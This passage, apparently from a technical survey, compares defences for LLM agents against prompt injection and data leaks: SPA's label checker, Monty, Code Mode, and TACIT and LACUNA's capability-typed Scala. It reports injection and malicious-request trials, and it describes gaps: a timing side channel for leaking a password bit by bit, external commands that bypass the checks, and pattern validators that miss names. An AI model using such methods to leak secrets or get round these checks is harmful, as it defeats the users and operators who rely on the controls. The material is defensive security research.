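| `retrieve` | Loads a result saved from an earlier request |
| `tool` | Calls an outside function |
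| `q-llm` | Has a quarantined model turn text into structured data |
| `display` | Shows something to the user |
| `condition` | Chooses between two branches |
| `loop` | Repeats steps for each item in a collection |

The language has no arithmetic and no way to define functions. A step can use only constants, variables, parts of variables, and lists or records built from them. The checker can therefore determine from the plan alone which values may reach which tool.

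Every value has one label for secrecy and another for trust. A value made from several others gets the highest secrecy and the lowest trust among them. The checker allows a tool call if both of these hold:

```
secrecy of inputs and branch <= highest secrecy the tool may receive
trust of inputs and branch   >= lowest trust the tool accepts
```

"Branch" here means the data that decided whether the step would run. If the tools for paying and sending mail accept only trusted data, the checker treats the invoice plan like this:

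```
1  tool       newest_mail -> message         message is untrusted
2  q-llm      message -> invoice             invoice is untrusted
3  condition  invoice.valid eq true          both branches are untrusted
4             if true:  tool pay(...)        refused
5             if false: tool send_mail(...)  refused
```

Line 5 sends fixed text to a fixed address, both written by the planner. The checker still rejects it, because an attacker's message could determine whether it runs. Rejecting such calls covers the attack in which false data selects the wrong branch. Passing data through the quarantined model doesn't make it more trustworthy, so the model's summary of an untrusted message is also untrusted.

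If any tool call fails the check, SPA runs none of the plan and doesn't tell the planner why. Otherwise the planner could keep revising an unsafe plan until it passed.

The checker would refuse a genuine invoice from Acme for the same reason as a fake one. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the checker rejects many legitimate plans, because much useful work requires acting on outside information. They suggest letting a value's trust rise after an explicit check. For an invoice, that might mean comparing the account number with the one on file.

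SPA also protects agents that remember earlier requests. A user might ask an agent on Monday to save an invoice's details and on Tuesday to pay it. If the planner read the saved text on Tuesday, an instruction hidden in that text could affect the new plan. SPA therefore shows the planner only a description of the saved details. A plan can retrieve the details, but they keep the labels they had on Monday.

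Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks with malicious text planted in the tools' results. Without label checks, 4 of 949 attacks succeeded, all in banking, and none succeeded with the checks. Fixing the plan may have provided most of the protection, but every version they compared had a fixed plan, so the test doesn't show how many attacks would have failed without one. The attacks also relied on planted instructions, so they are a weak test of attacks that supply only a false account number.

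### Python or a smaller language

Compile-and-execute doesn't require a particular language. Piet and colleagues would accept ordinary Python or Rust as well as a structured list of calls. Girrens and Wang want a small language because it lets a checker find every connection between data and actions. In full Python, a program can compute the name of a function as it runs or hide a decision inside a calculation, so a checker has to guess what the program will do or reject it. TACIT and LACUNA try to get similar checks from the type system of a general-purpose language.

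Girrens and Wang also expect models to write a few uniform steps more reliably than general-purpose code. Their evidence is thin, since they didn't test the same planner with Python. With the label checks off and the real tools available, about 19% of single-request runs stopped before the plan started. The only steps left before that point were writing a plan and passing the syntax check, so the small model they used, GPT-5.4 nano, probably wrote many invalid plans. Varda and Pai's argument about training data also counts against a new language, because models have seen huge amounts of real code but none in SPA's language.

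But this experience can also mislead a model that has to write restricted Python. Pydantic's *Limitations* lists common features that Monty lacks, including generator functions, the `del` statement and third-party packages. A model used to ordinary Python will try to use them. Pydantic's policy is to add the features that models try to use. Monty had no classes or `match` statement early in 2026, but it now has both.

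Until Monty supports a feature, the model has to rewrite any program that uses it. Willison (2026), in *pydantic-monty investigation*, found that unsupported features generally produce clear errors and don't let code escape into the host. Monty detects many unsupported features before the program starts, when the agent can fix its code without having read any outside text. Errors that appear later are harder to repair safely, because the program may already have read an attacker's message.

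Every feature Pydantic adds to Monty is more code that must be correct. But new Python features don't work in Monty until Pydantic implements them, so Monty avoids the problem that broke Caja, where guest code could use new JavaScript syntax as soon as a browser supported it.

### What is in use in late 2026

Monty has gone furthest as a product. Pydantic (2026) released version 1.7.0 on 24 November with the label "Production/Stable". FastMCP, a library for connecting agents to tools, runs model-written programs in Monty by default, and Hugging Face uses Monty to run such programs on its server for agents. Pydantic also sells a hosted version, which its *Agent Sandboxes* lists as a beta.

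Cloudflare's own server for agents uses Code Mode. One customer, the app builder Zite, reports millions of runs a day on the underlying isolates. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* still described the software as experimental in August 2026.

| Design | Language | Can the model write more code after reading outside text? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monty | Subset of Python | Yes | In products |
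| Code Mode | JavaScript | Yes | In products, labeled experimental |
| SPA | Six kinds of step | No | Research prototype |
| Compile-and-execute | Any suitable language | No | Proposal, with no agent built |

The interpreters in products limit what an agent's program can reach, but they don't stop an injected message from influencing the next program the model writes. A developer could add that protection to Monty or Code Mode by having the model write the whole program first and sending the program's output to the user without showing it to the model. Most agents today look at a result before deciding what to do next, and an agent built this way could not.

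## Capabilities tracked in types: TACIT and LACUNA

Suppose a company asks an agent to compare two versions of a confidential contract. The agent is allowed to read the files and to use the network, which it needs because the model that writes its programs runs on another company's servers. If one of those programs prints the contract, the text goes to those servers as part of the model's next input. This could happen because of an injected instruction or a carelessly written program.

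A sandbox doesn't prevent the leak, because each step is within the agent's permissions. Object capabilities don't prevent it either, because a program that holds a reference to the contract and a function for printing is free to pass data from one to the other. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, a system designed to reject such programs before they run. The agent writes its programs in Scala 3, a typed language whose compiler can track which capabilities each value holds.

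### Capture sets

A type tells the compiler what kind of value an expression produces, such as text or a number. *Capture checking*, a feature of Scala 3, adds a *capture set*, which lists the capabilities that the value retains. Here are two functions in a program that holds a file `f`:

```
(s: String) => s.trim         has type   String -> String
(s: String) => f.write(s)     has type   String ->{f} Unit
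```

The function on the first line removes spaces from the ends of a text. It retains no capabilities, so its type has a plain arrow, and Scala calls it *pure*. The function on the second line writes the text to the file and returns nothing useful, which Scala calls `Unit`. Its type names `f`. The arrow `=>` in a type means that the function may retain any capabilities.

The compiler works out most capture sets itself. It also tracks capabilities through other objects. A logger that writes to `f` has the type `Logger^{f}`, so a function that uses the logger can't be typed as pure. The compiler must list every capability a function uses, and may also list some that the function never uses.

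A programmer can therefore require an argument of type `String -> String`, and the compiler will reject any function that retains a capability. Odersky and colleagues call this *local purity*, meaning that one part of a program must have no side effects while the rest can still read files and send messages.

### Why a file can't leave its block

TACIT's library hands out capabilities for the length of a block of code. The function `requestFileSystem` creates a capability for one directory, passes it to the block, and ends the access when the block returns. An agent might try to keep the access for later:

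```
1  val reader = requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
2      () => fs.access("notes.txt").read()
3  }
4  reader()
```

Line 2 returns a function that would read the file only when line 4 calls it, after the block has ended. The function's type, `() ->{fs} String`, includes `fs`. But `reader` exists outside the block, where there is no `fs`, so the type of `reader` can't include `fs`. The compiler finds no valid type for the result and rejects the program. If line 2 read the file immediately and returned the text, the result would be an ordinary `String` and the compiler would accept it.

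The same rule covers objects that the block gets from `fs`. The file that `fs.access` returns has `fs` in its capture set, so it can't leave the block either. A programmer using a caretaker would need a membrane to get the same protection. Some checks still happen at run time. For example, the library raises an error if a program asks for a path outside the directory.

### Working on a secret inside a wrapper

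Keeping a file inside its block doesn't stop the block from printing the contents. For this, TACIT has a wrapper called `Classified`. The user marks certain directories as classified, and the library returns the contents of their files inside the wrapper. Its most important method is this one:

```
def map[U](f: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The method applies a function to the hidden value and wraps the result again. The plain arrow means that the function must be pure. An agent working with a secret key could write these lines:

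```
val key: Classified[String] = readClassified("secrets/github.txt")
key.map(s => s.trim)          // accepted
key.map(s => println(s))      // rejected
```

The compiler accepts the second line because trimming text needs no capabilities. Printing requires a capability for input and output, so the type of the function on the third line includes that capability and doesn't match the plain arrow. In one experiment by Odersky and colleagues, an agent tried to print a GitHub key this way, and the compiler reported that the capability "cannot flow into capture set {}", the empty set.

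An agent can't get around this by opening a file inside `map`, since `requestFileSystem` needs the same capability as printing. Copying the secret to a variable outside the function fails too, because the compiler tracks changes to variables. The method that unwraps the value requires a separate capability that the agent doesn't have.

To summarize a contract, the agent needs a model that can read it. TACIT's `chat` function sends wrapped text to a second model that the user trusts, usually one running locally, and wraps the reply. The agent can then write the summary to a classified file or show it to the user.

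The library has two output channels. One returns to the hosted model, and the other goes only to the user's terminal. Both carry the same text when the agent prints an ordinary value, but if it prints a wrapped summary, the user gets the summary and the model gets `Classified(****)`. If the user then asks how long the summary is, the agent can compute the length inside `map` and print it without receiving the text or the number.

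The wrapper protects only the files the user has marked, so a password in an unmarked settings file reaches the hosted model as plain text. Unmarked files can also contain injected instructions. TACIT limits what the next program can do, but it doesn't stop these instructions from influencing that program.

### What the guarantee depends on

Odersky and colleagues require three properties of the agent's language:

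- *Capability safety*: code can't forge a capability or make the compiler forget that a value retains one.
- *Capability completeness*: capabilities control every effect that matters for safety, apart from those the system can contain at run time.
- *Local purity*: types can limit a piece of code to certain capabilities, or to none.

The object-capability model already requires unforgeable references and control over all outside effects, a combination known as capability safety. The new requirement is that the compiler also track capabilities, so that a type can require their absence.

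Ordinary Scala has several ways to lose that record. With a cast, for example, a programmer can declare that a function is pure even though it writes to a file. Scala's *Safe Mode* describes a restricted version of the language for untrusted code:

- It bans casts and pattern matches that the compiler can't check.
- It bans a module of deliberately unsafe features and the annotations that switch off checks.
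- It bans reflection at run time.
- It requires capture checking, including for changes to variables.
- It allows global objects only if their own code is safe.

Exceptions are the main effect handled at run time rather than tracked in types. Almost any code can raise one, for instance by dividing by zero, so recording them all in types would be too cumbersome. But a function could put a secret in an error message, so TACIT catches errors from the agent's code and turns them into values, which it can wrap like any others. Scala also prevents exceptions from carrying capabilities, as Joe-E does.

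The trusted computing base consists of the Scala compiler, the software that runs the compiled code, TACIT's library and the local model. The reusable part of the library is about 1,000 lines, but the compiler is a large program and must check every snippet an agent writes correctly. The service behind the local model must not retain data between requests, since the compiler can't check whether it saves a secret and repeats it in a later answer. TACIT's security doesn't depend on the hosted model, even if an attacker controls it completely.

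The implementation may be weaker than the design. In the paper, the compiler enforces safe mode. The project's documentation, lampepfl's *TACIT*, instead describes a validator that searches the agent's code for forbidden patterns, and a planned switch to the compiler's safe mode. Someone who adds a database function to the library also has to forbid the names through which agents could reach Java's database library directly. If they forget one, the agent can bypass the new function and its capability. The critical flaw in `ses` in 2023 came from a text search of this kind.

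The documentation also tells users to switch off the built-in file, shell and network tools in agents such as Claude Code. Otherwise the agent can read the secret directory without writing any Scala.

### Why capabilities can be global

E and Joe-E keep capabilities out of global variables, where nobody could withhold them. Capture checking makes it possible to withhold them anyway. Scala can offer a global console, for example, because every function that uses it says so in its type:

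```
() => Console.out.println("hi")     has type   () ->{Console.out} Unit
```

The compiler won't accept this function where the program requires a pure one. A global object that uses the console must declare `uses Console`.

This spares programmers the extra parameters that E requires, so existing programs need less restructuring. In Scala, for example, a log file can be global. A programmer who prefers to pass it can list the log among each function's requirements and let the compiler supply it at every call.

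The protection then depends on reading the types. A function that accepts an argument of type `() => Unit` lets that argument use any global capability, including ones added later. In E, code without a reference to the console can't print, regardless of what arguments its caller accepts.

### The safety experiment

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT with two hosted models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5. The agent worked on a small Scala project that contained a directory of API keys, a database and confidential documents. The researchers paired each of 12 ordinary tasks, such as listing the functions in a web program or summarizing a confidential incident report, with 10 injected instructions, which gave 120 trials. Some instructions were disguised as system messages or described the secrets as only test data. The most advanced contained ready-to-run Scala code for reading the secret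 files.

In another 11 trials, the user was the attacker. The user asked for secrets outright in five of them and used a pretext in the other six, such as posing as an administrator replacing passwords in an emergency. Each model went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped in `Classified` and once with them as plain text. A trial counted as a leak if any secret appeared in the agent's output.

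| Model | Secrets | Leaks in 120 injection trials | Leaks in 11 malicious requests | Trials without a leak |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Wrapped | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain text | 0 | 2 | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Wrapped | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Plain text | 3 | 8 | 91.6% |

The wrapper made no difference to Sonnet's injection results because none of those attacks worked on Sonnet even with plain text. The clearest evidence that the wrapper helps is that MiniMax's leaks on malicious requests fell from eight to none. The type system gave the weaker model the same protection as the stronger one, as its designers predicted.

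They built this test to measure the one property that the types are meant to guarantee, so it is a good check that the parts work together. It provides little evidence about other kinds of attack. The injected text was written to persuade a model, and the trials didn't include a systematic search for programs that the compiler wrongly accepts, like the one AlHamdan and Staicu did for JavaScript sandboxes. Such a program could leak a secret no matter how well the models behaved in these 131 trials.

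Odersky and colleagues also adapted TACIT to AgentDojo, the public benchmark on which Girrens and Wang tested SPA. In tests with two other models, the benchmark counted one attack as successful. The attacker had praised a hotel in another hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user. The researchers reasonably blame the scoring rule, which checks only whether the answer names the hotel the attacker promoted.

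In this version, the agent received mail, bank transactions and reviews only inside the wrapper, so the planted instructions never reached its model. That probably explains more of the result than purity does. The banking functions include a `sendMoney` that requires no capability, so a function that makes a payment can apparently pass as pure and run inside `map`. A second model that has processed the attacker's text could then supply the payment details.

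### LACUNA: filling a gap in a running program

In TACIT the agent writes a program, gets the output and writes another. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the request to the model inside the program. The same research group published it in May, two months after TACIT. A programmer writes `agent("...")` wherever a model should work out a value. Programming-language researchers call this kind of placeholder a *typed hole*, because the surrounding code determines what type of value must fill it.

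When the program reaches the hole, LACUNA does the following:

1. It sends the model the task, the expected type, the surrounding source code and a list of the names available at that point.
2. It inserts the model's code into the source and runs the Scala compiler on it, with the same settings as for the original program.
3. If the compiler accepts the code, the program runs it and continues with the result. If not, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to a limit.

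The model's code can use only the variables and tools that a programmer could have used at that point. These include the `agent` function, so the code can divide a large task into smaller holes. With capture checking switched on, the names available at the hole act as the agent's permissions. For example, code in a hole inside a function that receives only a read-only file can't use the network, even if the model follows an injected instruction to do so.

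LACUNA accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a balance of 100 and a request to subtract 50 and return the new balance as a number. The model answers with two lines:

```
balance -= 50
s"remaining: $balance"
```

The second line produces text instead of a number, so the compiler rejects both lines and the balance stays at 100. An interpreter that found the mistake only when it reached the second line would already have subtracted 50, and a second attempt would subtract another 50. The protection covers only mistakes that the compiler can find. Code that compiles can still stop halfway, for example if a network connection fails after the first of two payments.

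LACUNA also makes `Classified` more flexible. In TACIT, the hosted model has to write the function for `map` without knowing what the document contains. In LACUNA, that function can contain a hole for the local model:

```
contract.map { text =>
    local.agent[String]("find the notice period in text")
}
```

The hosted model writes these lines without receiving the contract. When they run, the local model receives the contract and writes code tailored to it, and the compiler checks that this code is pure too. An instruction hidden in the contract might lead the local model to return the wrong notice period, but that code can't send the contract anywhere.

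### How often the compiler said no

Zhao and colleagues first tested the compiler without a model, on about 400 hand-made combinations of program and inserted code. The compiler accepted the valid combinations and rejected the rest. They then ran LACUNA on two public benchmarks. BrowseComp-Plus has 830 difficult research questions, and τ²-bench simulates conversations with customer-service agents.

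| Task | Model | Code rejected before running |
|---|---|---:|
| Research questions | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.6% |
| Retail customer service | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.4% |
| Retail customer service | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.2% |
| Telecom customer service | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89% |

DeepSeek averaged 0.7 retries per research question, and about two-thirds of the questions needed none. It averaged 7.1 retries per retail conversation. Zhao and colleagues explain that conversational code is harder to write because it has to combine earlier answers, tool results and company rules.

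These percentages include every kind of error the compiler found, from a misspelled name to a leaked capability, so they don't measure how many attacks the compiler stopped. They mostly reflect how well each model writes Scala. At the 89% rate, the rejected code did no harm, but the agent made little progress.

On AgentDojo, 8 of 1,898 attacks succeeded against LACUNA, seven with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with o4-mini-high. In the same comparison, the only successful attack against TACIT was the hotel case. Zhao and colleagues consider this consistent with a limit they accept, that an attacker can still persuade the model to misuse a capability the task needs. For example, an agent that has to send messages can be persuaded to send the wrong one, and its code will still compile.

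### Limits the designers admit

A pure function can still leak information through its running time. An agent could pass `map` a function that loops for ten seconds if the first letter of a password is "a" and returns at once otherwise. The result stays wrapped, but the agent could learn the answer from the delay. Looping forever instead could reveal the same information. Odersky and colleagues exclude these channels and describe a leak of a single bit, but the types don't stop an agent from repeating the process for the rest of the password.

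External commands are a wider gap. The library can let an agent run commands from a list, but the compiler cannot control a program once it has started. An example in the library's documentation allows `pip` and `python`. A Python program can open any file the operating system lets it open, so it could read the secrets and send them elsewhere. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox where security is critical.

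Capture checking is also unfinished. Odersky and colleagues call Scala 3 the only production-ready language with capabilities tracked in types, but Scala's own documentation describes the feature as "still highly experimental and unstable". Researchers have proved that its basic rules are sound. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) extends the rules so that types can refer to kinds of capability as well as individual ones, and proves the extended rules type-safe in the proof assistant Lean. These proofs cover a small formal language rather than the compiler, and Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode still needs a separate argument for capability safety and local purity.

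Finally, Scala still depends on careful taming, as Joe-E does, because people have to vouch for some library code. Safe code may call a module that breaks the rules if a programmer has marked it `@assumeSafe`. One of Scala's examples is a cache that stores a function's results in a variable the compiler doesn't track. This is harmless if the variable holds only those results and the function always gives the same answer for the same input, but the programmer has to establish both. Another example is an object that sends mail after asking the user for confirmation. The type of its `sendMail` method doesn't record that it sends anything, so a function that calls it can apparently pass as pure. The user's confirmation would then be the only thing preventing a wrapped secret from being sent over the network.

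### Can E or Joe-E do the same?

Odersky and colleagues argue that E and Joe-E can't express local purity because they control capabilities only at run time. To get it, they say, such a language would have to track capabilities in types or prevent all functions from retaining any. This is fair to E, which has no static types. It is wrong about Joe-E, whose verifier checks programs before they run. A Joe-E programmer could write this interface for functions that process a secret:

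```
public interface Transform extends Immutable {
    String apply(String secret);
}
```

As with Joe-E's image decoder, the object can't hold a capability, and its argument carries none. A Joe-E version of `Classified` that accepted only a `Transform` would therefore reject a function that printed the secret. Mettler and colleagues also cite their earlier work verifying that Joe-E methods were *functionally pure*, meaning that they have no side effects and always give the same result for the same input. Joe-E can do this without restricting all functions, because only classes declared `Immutable` follow the stricter rule.

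Joe-E can also keep borrowed objects from escaping. The Waterken server lets a piece of code work on a vat's objects during a transaction, but must prevent the code from keeping or returning any of them. It requires both the code and its result to be immutable, so neither can hold a reference to a mutable object.

Scala's types are more precise. Joe-E can require that an object retain no capabilities, but it can't require that a function passed to it retain only a particular log. In Waterken, a transaction can't return any mutable object, even a harmless new list, whereas a Scala block can return anything that doesn't retain the borrowed capability. Scala programmers can also write a short function in place, and the compiler works out what it retains. In Joe-E, they would have to define a class and declare it immutable.

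Even a language without static types can run code that has no capabilities. In Hardened JavaScript, a host can take a function's source text, evaluate it in a fresh compartment without endowments and pass the resulting function the secret. Miller's confined calculator works on the same principle. But the host needs the source, because it can't tell which references an existing function holds.

| What the programmer wants | Hardened JavaScript | Joe-E | Scala 3 with capture checking |
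|---|---|---|---|
| Run a function that can't leak a secret | Evaluate its source in an empty compartment | Require an immutable object | Require a pure function |
| Let a function keep one particular capability | Supply only that one when creating it | Supply only that one when creating it | Name it in the function's type |
| Keep a borrowed file from outlasting its use | Revoke a caretaker | Revoke a caretaker, or accept only immutable results | Confine the file to a block |

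With tracked types, the compiler determines where access ends before the program starts, so a user who wants to cut off an agent halfway through a task still needs a caretaker, an object that can stop forwarding the agent's requests.

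## Expressiveness: what each approach gives up

Any rule strict enough to stop harmful programs also stops some harmless ones. People who design these systems usually discuss the cost as a loss of expressiveness, a word that covers four different things:

- Computable functions: the answers a program could work out from its input, given enough time and memory.
- Language features: the constructs, such as `with` or `finally`, that programmers use to write the program.
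- Existing libraries: the code that other people have already written for the language.
- Finished tasks: the jobs that a programmer or an agent completes in practice.

Most of the languages covered so far can compute whatever an ordinary Java or Python program could from the same data, because E, Joe-E, Hardened JavaScript, Monty and Scala's safe mode all have functions and loops. A compartment can't read the clock, but the host can give it the time. SPA is the clear exception, because its plans have no arithmetic. A plan can't add up two invoices unless the host provides a tool for sums or a quarantined model does the addition. SPA's loops run once for each item in a collection, which at least means that a plan can't loop forever by itself.

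The other losses are more common. According to Pydantic, Monty programs can't define their own exception classes, and Monty turns a generator expression into a complete list. Ordinary Python produces the items one at a time, so the same program gives the same answer in Monty but may need far more memory. Before Monty supported classes, Willison argued in *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* that such gaps hardly matter for model-written code, because models are good at rewriting a program after an error message.

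An error message helps less when a library is missing. Monty has no third-party packages, and Pydantic's *python subset*, which seems to describe a slightly earlier version, lists only thirteen standard modules that a program can import. To draw a chart, a model would have to write the drawing code itself or use a function from the host, if there is one, so the agent may fail to deliver the chart even though the language can compute it.

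### One task in four systems

Suppose a user wants a program to read one report, have a model summarize it, and post the summary to one address, the team's notice board. In each system, someone has to set up the program's access, and someone else, perhaps a model, writes the code. The sketches below leave out error handling.

In E, the program could look like this:

```
def shareSummary(report, model, board) {
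    def summary := model <- summarize(report.getText())
    when (summary) -> { board <- post(summary) }
}
```

The `when` block runs in a later turn, once the model has answered. The caller has to supply three objects. If `report` were an ordinary file object, the program could also overwrite the report, so the caller wraps it in an object that can only read it. The `board` object contains the address and has a single method for posting. To build it, someone must first tame a Java library for web requests. Any functions in between have to pass all three objects along.

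In Hardened JavaScript, the host can use the platform's own `fetch`, but it should not give `fetch` to the guest:

```
1  const post = harden(async text => {
2      await fetch('https://team.example/notes',
3          { method: 'POST', body: String(text) });
4  });
5  const guest = new Compartment({
6      globals: { readReport, summarize, post }, __options__: true
7  });
8  guest.evaluate('readReport().then(summarize).then(post)');
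```

The guest's program is the text on line 8. The host's author has to write `readReport` and `summarize` as carefully as `post`. An easy mistake, for example, would be to write `return fetch(...)` on line 2, which would give the guest the reply as a browser `Response` object. `lockdown()` doesn't freeze the `Response` prototype, so the guest could change how the host reads its own web replies. The function shown here avoids this by returning nothing useful.

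The Monty program is the shortest:

```
report = read_report()
post(summarize(report))
```

The host again supplies three functions. `read_report` takes no arguments, so the guest can't request a different file. A person could also approve the exact text while Monty is paused at the call to `post`.

All three programs can misuse the capabilities they hold in the same way. Calls to `post` go to a fixed address but can carry any text, so a guest can send the whole report instead of the summary. The report might also contain an instruction that makes the model write a misleading summary, which the program would post as usual.

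TACIT can prevent the first of these problems, at a price. If the report isn't marked as classified, the agent can use the library functions that Odersky and colleagues print:

```
1  requestFileSystem("/project") {
2      val report = access("/project/report.txt").read()
3      val summary = chat(s"Summarize the following: $report")
4      requestNetwork(Set("team.example")) {
5          httpPost("https://team.example/notes", summary)
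6      }
7  }
```

The agent could still post `report` on line 5. It also chooses the host name on line 4, so a user who wants to restrict the agent to one address needs a narrower function or a check on such requests.

If the user has marked the report as classified, lines 2 and 3 change:

```
val report = readClassified("/project/report.txt")
val summary = chat(report.map(r => s"Summarize the following: $r"))
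```

Now the summary is classified too, and the compiler rejects line 5 because `httpPost` accepts only ordinary text. If the agent tried to get around this by inserting the summary into a longer string, it would post the characters `Classified(****)` in place of the summary. The report is safe, but the agent can't finish the task. The user would have to add a function that posts classified text to the notice board, and the agent could also use that function to post the full report, because the summary and the report have the same type. Odersky and colleagues leave rules for releasing classified data to future work.

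SPA would also refuse to post the summary of a report that an outsider could have written, unless the posting tool accepts untrusted data.

### What old code still runs

The sketches are new programs, written to fit each system. The cost for existing programs varies much more:

| Approach | What it forbids | What people must rewrite | What old code still runs | What it checks, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
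| E | Ambient authority, changeable global variables | Everything, in a new language | Java classes that someone has tamed | References and guards, while the program runs |
| Joe-E | Changeable static fields, unapproved library methods, `finally` | Most Java code | Java that happens to pass the verifier | Source code, before the program runs |
| Caja | `with`, unwrapped access to the page | Little by hand, since the cajoler rewrites scripts | Many ordinary scripts | Source code in advance, then each property access |
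| Hardened JavaScript | Changes to built-ins after `lockdown()` | Code that patches built-ins or runs into the override mistake | Most npm libraries, according to the maintainers | Source text for a few patterns, then frozen objects at run time |
| Monty | Third-party packages, some Python syntax | Programs that use either | Short scripts within the subset | Much of the syntax in advance, host calls at run time |
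| CaMeL | User-defined functions | Programs organized around functions | Simple scripts within the subset | Labels, at each tool call |
| SPA | Arithmetic, functions, all but six kinds of step | The whole plan | None | Labels on the whole plan, before it starts |
| TACIT and LACUNA | Casts, reflection, libraries nobody has marked as safe | Tool descriptions, as typed Scala functions | Scala that passes safe mode | Types, before each piece of code runs |

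Hardened JavaScript can run the most existing code that programmers want to use, which helps explain why it has users and Joe-E has few. Existing code matters less for agents, because the model writes a new program each time. The developer has to prepare the set of functions the program can call. For the customer-service tests described below, Odersky and colleagues needed a few hundred lines of Scala per domain, which they compare to the length of the tool descriptions it replaced.

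### Functions and the EXPTIME argument

CaMeL's ban on user-defined functions is unusual for a Python subset. Odersky and colleagues argue that CaMeL couldn't lift it and still give guarantees before a program runs, unless it adopted an analysis that is too expensive. Take this program:

```
def tidy(text):
    return text.strip()

sender = tidy(message.sender)    # text from an outsider
account = tidy("DE12 3456")      # text from the user
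pay(account)
```

The payment is safe. To establish this without running the program, a checker has to follow both values through `tidy`. The simplest method, 0CFA, merges all calls to a function. Under 0CFA, `tidy` may return the outsider's text or the user's, so `account` might be untrusted and the checker would refuse the payment. A more precise method keeps the two calls apart by recording where in the program each one occurs. kCFA generalizes this by telling calls apart by the last k places from which the program made a call.

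The precise versions of kCFA can take a very long time. Van Horn and Mairson (2013) proved in *Deciding kCFA is complete for EXPTIME* that the problem is EXPTIME-complete for every k above zero, so the worst-case running time grows exponentially with program size for any algorithm. The simplest version, with k = 0, takes only polynomial time.

The growth comes from functions inside other functions:

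```
def f(x):
    def g(y):
        def use():
            return (x, y)
        use()
    g(1); g(2)
f(1); f(2)
```

Here `x` comes from one of two calls and `y` from one of two, so the analysis has to cover four cases for `use`. Thirty functions nested this way would produce more than a billion cases.

Declared types avoid the problem because the author of a function states what it accepts. In Scala, someone might write:

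```
def applyTo(text: String, f: String -> String): String = f(text)
```

The compiler checks the body of `applyTo` once, relying only on the declaration that `f` is pure. At each call, it checks that the argument is pure. It never has to work out which functions in the whole program might be passed as `f`. However, the author has to write the declaration, and the compiler may reject a safe program if its types don't include enough information to show that it is safe.

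The theorem is sound, but it only partly supports the argument against CaMeL. CaMeL checks labels while the program runs, when the exact function being called is known, so it could presumably carry labels through user-defined functions without advance analysis. TACIT offers a guarantee before the program runs, but CaMeL already works without one and would lose nothing by continuing to do so.

Even a checker that works in advance has other options. *Resolving and Exploiting the k-CFA Paradox* (Might, Smaragdakis and Van Horn, 2013) showed that the same analysis takes polynomial time on typical object-oriented programs. An object in those programs copies all the values it needs at one place, when the program creates it, so the analysis doesn't have to combine values from many different calls. The paper used this finding to design m-CFA, a polynomial version for functional languages.

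An exponential worst case may also never come up. Van Horn and Mairson point out that type inference for the language ML has one too, and that programmers "have happily gone on programming". They add that flow analysis, unlike ML type inference, has been slow on large programs. But agents usually write short programs, few of which contain thirty nested functions.

Declared types also can't replace CaMeL's labels, because they don't record where a value came from. A better reason to prefer types is that the compiler can check each function separately and reject a bad one before the program runs.

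### Tool calls compared with typed programs

Whether agents finish fewer tasks under these restrictions is a question for experiments. Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark. The same model either called tools directly or wrote Scala programs that called equivalent functions. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over ten runs:

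| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, TACIT | Retail, tool calls | Retail, TACIT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

TACIT did better in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. Odersky and colleagues credit the compiler's error messages and the structured results that typed functions return. Between 0.3% and 7.9% of the programs needed a second attempt.

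These results show that models can write Scala for such tasks, but they provide little evidence of how much tracking capabilities hinders them. The functions have signatures such as `cancelReservation(reservationId: String): Reservation`, which include no capabilities, so the capture checker had little to reject. No third group wrote ordinary Python or unrestricted Scala, so the gain might also come from writing programs of any kind.

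SWE-bench Lite is a harder test because the agent has to handle files and run shell commands through TACIT's library. Each of its 300 tasks is to fix a real bug reported on GitHub. MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of five bugs. Odersky and colleagues suspect that shell work is less natural through their library, but they tested only one model, and a difference of five could easily be chance.

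In their own safety test, wrapping the secrets didn't reduce the number of ordinary tasks the agents completed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 99.2% of trials with wrapped secrets and 83.3% with plain text, while MiniMax M2.5 succeeded in 90.0% and 88.3%. The large difference for Sonnet probably has more to do with the test than with types, because with plain text Sonnet often ran out of time or turns, or stopped to warn the user about an injected instruction, and all of these outcomes counted as failures.

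LACUNA did worse than tool calling on τ²-bench. Zhao and colleagues used 392 tasks in four domains, with the models' reasoning switched off. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 90.0% of tasks with tool calling and 76.0% with LACUNA. The gap was largest in retail, at 80.9% against 58.8%. Zhao and colleagues describe the overall result as "on par", which is hard to accept when DeepSeek failed about 55 more tasks with LACUNA. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a smaller gap, 33.2% against 29.1%, and did slightly better with LACUNA in one domain.

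LACUNA and TACIT both use Scala, so the language alone doesn't explain why performance dropped with one and not the other. The two tests used different models and settings, and the compiler rejected retail code far more often in LACUNA's test than in TACIT's. LACUNA's best score on the research questions of BrowseComp-Plus was 27.1%, with DeepSeek, but Zhao and colleagues didn't run an ordinary agent on them for comparison.

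### AgentDojo: tasks finished and attacks stopped

AgentDojo measures finished tasks and successful attacks together. Zhao and colleagues compare three systems on two models, taking the figures for CaMeL and TACIT from the earlier papers:

| Model | Measure | CaMeL | TACIT | LACUNA |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Banking tasks finished | 52.8% | 56.9% | 63.2% |
| | Workspace tasks finished | 53.8% | 50.5% | 56.3% |
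| | Slack tasks finished | 48.6% | 40.0% | 42.9% |
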